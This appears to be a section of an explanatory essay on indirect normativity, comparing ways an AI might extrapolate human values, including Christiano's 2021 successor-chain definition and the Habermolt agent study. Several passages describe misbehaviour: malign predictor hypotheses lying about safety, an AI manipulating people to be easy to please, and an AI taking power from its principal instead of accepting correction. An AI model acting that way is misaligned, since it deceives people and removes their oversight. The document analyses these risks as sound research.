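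| Extrapolation from a theory of human decisions | Low in use, perhaps high while learning the theory | Moderate, because nobody can check the result | Needs a theory that nobody has | Freedom to leave philosophical questions open |
| Real people deliberating over time | None from simulated deliberators | Low for final values, higher for irreversible plans | Can begin now | Speed |

### Emulation and abstract prediction

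Designers could openly run one emulation of a consenting volunteer instead of letting an AI run millions inside its predictor. The emulation could talk to people outside, ask for changes to her surroundings and go on living after she had answered. If the hardware ran her at 1,000 times normal speed, a century of reflection would take about five weeks. At normal speed, it would take the full century, and she would have little advantage over the volunteer thinking for herself. A single run would also show only one of the courses her reflection might take.

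Brain emulation may arrive too late. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* predicts that by the time anyone can emulate a human brain, somebody will probably have already built a nonhuman AI. Christiano has made a similar prediction, reasoning that a simulation of anything much like a human mind would itself be a powerful AI.

An AI that predicts abstractly could start much sooner, but it could go wrong even without malign hypotheses. In an online discussion, one researcher described how a predictor might infer a person's goals, then use its own planning ability to predict what she would do. If it planned well but was only fairly good at identifying goals, its predictions might look right for a long time. For example, if a deliberator wanted a stable society, it might conclude that she wanted an obedient one and predict an excellent plan for making everyone obey.

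The researcher thought that a very accurate predictor would be safe but a partly accurate one would be dangerous. Another participant doubted that designers would need a deep understanding of planning to avoid this danger, since machine learning can produce approximate models of people as it does of other systems. Both agreed that making such predictions reliable was a problem. Modelling people closely would make mistakes in these predictions less likely, but it could create the person the AI was trying to understand.

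### Imitation by a language model

People already use language models to take part in deliberations for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without involving the user at the time. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks statements that the agents have proposed. A voting rule combines the rankings to choose the winning statement.

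Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote from their notes with those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Opinions in the same discussion were more alike when agents worked from notes, with an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 after interviews, on a standard measure where identical texts score 1. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

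These results suggest that the language model's default view of a topic was replacing the information the agent had about its user. The evidence is modest, because only 33 of the opinions followed an interview and people may sometimes really agree. No hostile agents planted these defaults, but a malign hypothesis would work through the same weakness, which is that the model's prior fills the gaps when it has too little information about someone.

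Using several language models might not solve this. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, with a similarity score of 0.747. An AI that checked one model's imitation against another's might therefore mistake a tendency the models share for the user's view.

Habermolt's users can correct their agents by editing their notes, opinions and rankings, and a weekly email shows them an action that another language model has flagged as possibly misrepresenting them. This works because a user can read an opinion and say whether she holds it, but she can't say whether she would hold it after two centuries of thought.

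Low and colleagues cite a proposal by Jarrett and others (2025) that an agent should count as representing someone if it leads the group to the outcome she would have reached herself. Researchers can test this in a discussion the person can join. They can also train systems to predict slower judgements, for example by combining many opinions formed in 30 seconds or ten minutes with fewer that took hours. But Christiano imagined deliberations that would last much longer than that.

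### The 2021 definition

Christiano later proposed a definition that relies on people living much more ordinary lives. It appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an ARC report mainly about training an AI to answer truthfully about things people can't see. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, so that everything looks fine on the screen. An AI that could predict the camera's picture would in some sense know about the theft, and its designers want it to report the theft when asked.

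Suppose designers solve this problem, and a man uses the AI to decide what to do. He considers the futures the AI might bring about and picks the person in them whom he would most trust to decide for him. This will usually be himself a day later. If he would miss a meal in one future and eat well in another, he would probably choose the version of himself who ate. The AI predicts whom that version would choose, then whom that person would choose, and so on through a long chain. It then takes the action it expects the last person in the chain to like best. The man may not know whether some alien form of life matters morally, but he can leave the question to a successor who has learned enough to answer it.

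Christiano gave two reasons for changing the definition when a reader asked. He was mainly concerned that an AI might be able to gain power but not to reason about the very abstract 2012 definition. He was also somewhat worried about relying on hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike real life, because they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The 2021 version requires easy predictions about people and predictions that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway. Ideally, nobody in the chain would be able to tell that they were helping to define an AI's goal.

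Neither reason concerns mind crime or malign hypotheses, but the change affects both. Nobody in the chain has to wake up alone in a virtual world. But the AI considers many futures that will never happen. If it closely modelled ten versions of every day for a year, it would simulate 3,650 days of the man's life. Christiano and colleagues expect it to use rules of thumb instead, and they do not think it could predict the thoughts of distant future people in any detail.

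One argument is that an AI wouldn't need to model the deliberators closely. It would have to keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf, and use that influence once they had decided what they wanted. This takes predictions similar to those an AI competing for power has to make about its own future copies, so a well-designed AI of equal ability should manage too. Agents in a malign hypothesis would gain little by lying about people's final values if the AI planned to wait and ask. They could still lie about which plans keep people safe and in control, and people might discover the lie too late.

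Ordinary manipulation is another danger. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, he decides to devote his life to making paperclips and can find nothing wrong with how he reached that decision. They suggest comparing this future with others that would have looked equally good to him beforehand. If he would have found paperclips pointless after almost any other advertisement, the AI should not treat his enthusiasm as his considered view.

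This comparison can also give the wrong answer. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, most of the futures the AI compares might contain mad people, and it might conclude that madness is the proper result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to consider which unfamiliar conditions could damage human reasoning, even if it cannot explain how.

The AI might also try to make people easy to please instead of helping them. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose that a future should be judged by people who don't live in it. The AI then gains nothing by manipulating its inhabitants, but the judges may not want the same things as the inhabitants.

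The reader who asked about the change objected that the chain might lead to people in very unlikely futures, whom the AI had no other reason to understand. Christiano replied that the chain should stay with people very similar to those who will really exist. He was less confident about someone who realises that the AI made a serious mistake years earlier. If she says so, the AI might choose a different future in which she never exists, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

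Using more familiar people makes the definition less precise. In principle, people could write out the 2012 definition as a program. The 2021 version still needs a way to get truthful answers from the AI. It also needs a way to combine the preferences of many possible successors, because the AI can't be sure which future will happen. Christiano and colleagues offered it as an illustration and did not claim that it was fully precise or necessarily desirable.

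### Extrapolation without simulated people

Another approach is to work out people's values from a theory of how they make decisions. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* illustrates this with an AI that is friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Researchers would first identify the worm's decision procedure, then decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and finally build the AI. The post acknowledges that humans are far more complicated, but argues that there is no reason the method should require simulated researchers for them.

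If scientists found the theory by ordinary research, an AI could apply it without running a deliberation. But an AI that had to learn the theory itself might still create moral patients. In a discussion with Christiano, one researcher proposed training an AI on artificial agents with known goals until it could infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and then showing it humans. Christiano objected that the artificial agents would have to be very similar to humans. Even an AI that can't solve Sudoku puzzles can see that humans solve them, so it would notice if the training agents could not. The researcher admitted that letting the AI build its own models of humans carried a high risk of mind crime, but thought that Christiano's approach did too.

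The theory must also separate what people value from the mistakes they make. If someone takes a homeopathic pill because she wrongly thinks it will cure her, the AI should infer that she wants to be well. Christiano accepted that observing people was the right place to start, but doubted that there is always a fixed set of values to find. People have conflicting preferences that change as they reflect. If a committee has not yet agreed on a compromise, for example, the AI might have to predict how its members would go on arguing, which brings back the deliberation that the theory was supposed to replace.

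Another participant pointed out that there would be no feedback to show whether the AI had extracted the wrong values, so researchers would have to get the science of the mind right on the first attempt. Agents in a malign hypothesis could exploit this too.

A partial theory might still be useful. In a later discussion, a critic of indirect normativity argued that a better understanding of values could help detect when a simulated deliberation had gone wrong, for example through social pressure among the deliberators. Someone replied that the deliberators could look for such problems themselves. The critic did not trust idealised people to notice every problem that living people had noticed, or to notice them before changing themselves.

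### Real people and an AI that waits

Real people could do all the deliberating while an AI protected them and deferred to their decisions. This creates no simulated deliberators, and the AI eventually finds out what people conclude. But a century of reflection would take a century of real time, so some of the people who begin it will die before it ends, and their successors may want something else. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a risk people already face, since everyone makes choices that affect what kind of person they will become.

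Proposals to model the deliberators less closely assume that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gains influence for them to use later. They also assume that people would accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for instructions on difficult moral questions. If another AI could take control by acting first, waiting might deprive people of any chance to deliberate.

The AI must also leave people in control while it waits. Christiano has warned that an AI designed to pursue someone's indirectly defined long-term values would probably take power away from that person in the short term. It could do this without malice if it expected to serve those values better by acting alone. An AI that defers has to accept correction even when it thinks it can predict how the deliberation will end.

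Help from an AI could speed up the deliberation, but it could also change the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses how to support people's thinking without manipulating them or making them too dependent on AI. It cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that personalised counterarguments from an AI could lastingly reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such counterarguments could presumably weaken true beliefs too. The paper also warns that people may give in to an AI's suggestions or objections. It suggests that knowing that AI makes false statements could make people more careful, but this protection would weaken as the AI became more accurate.
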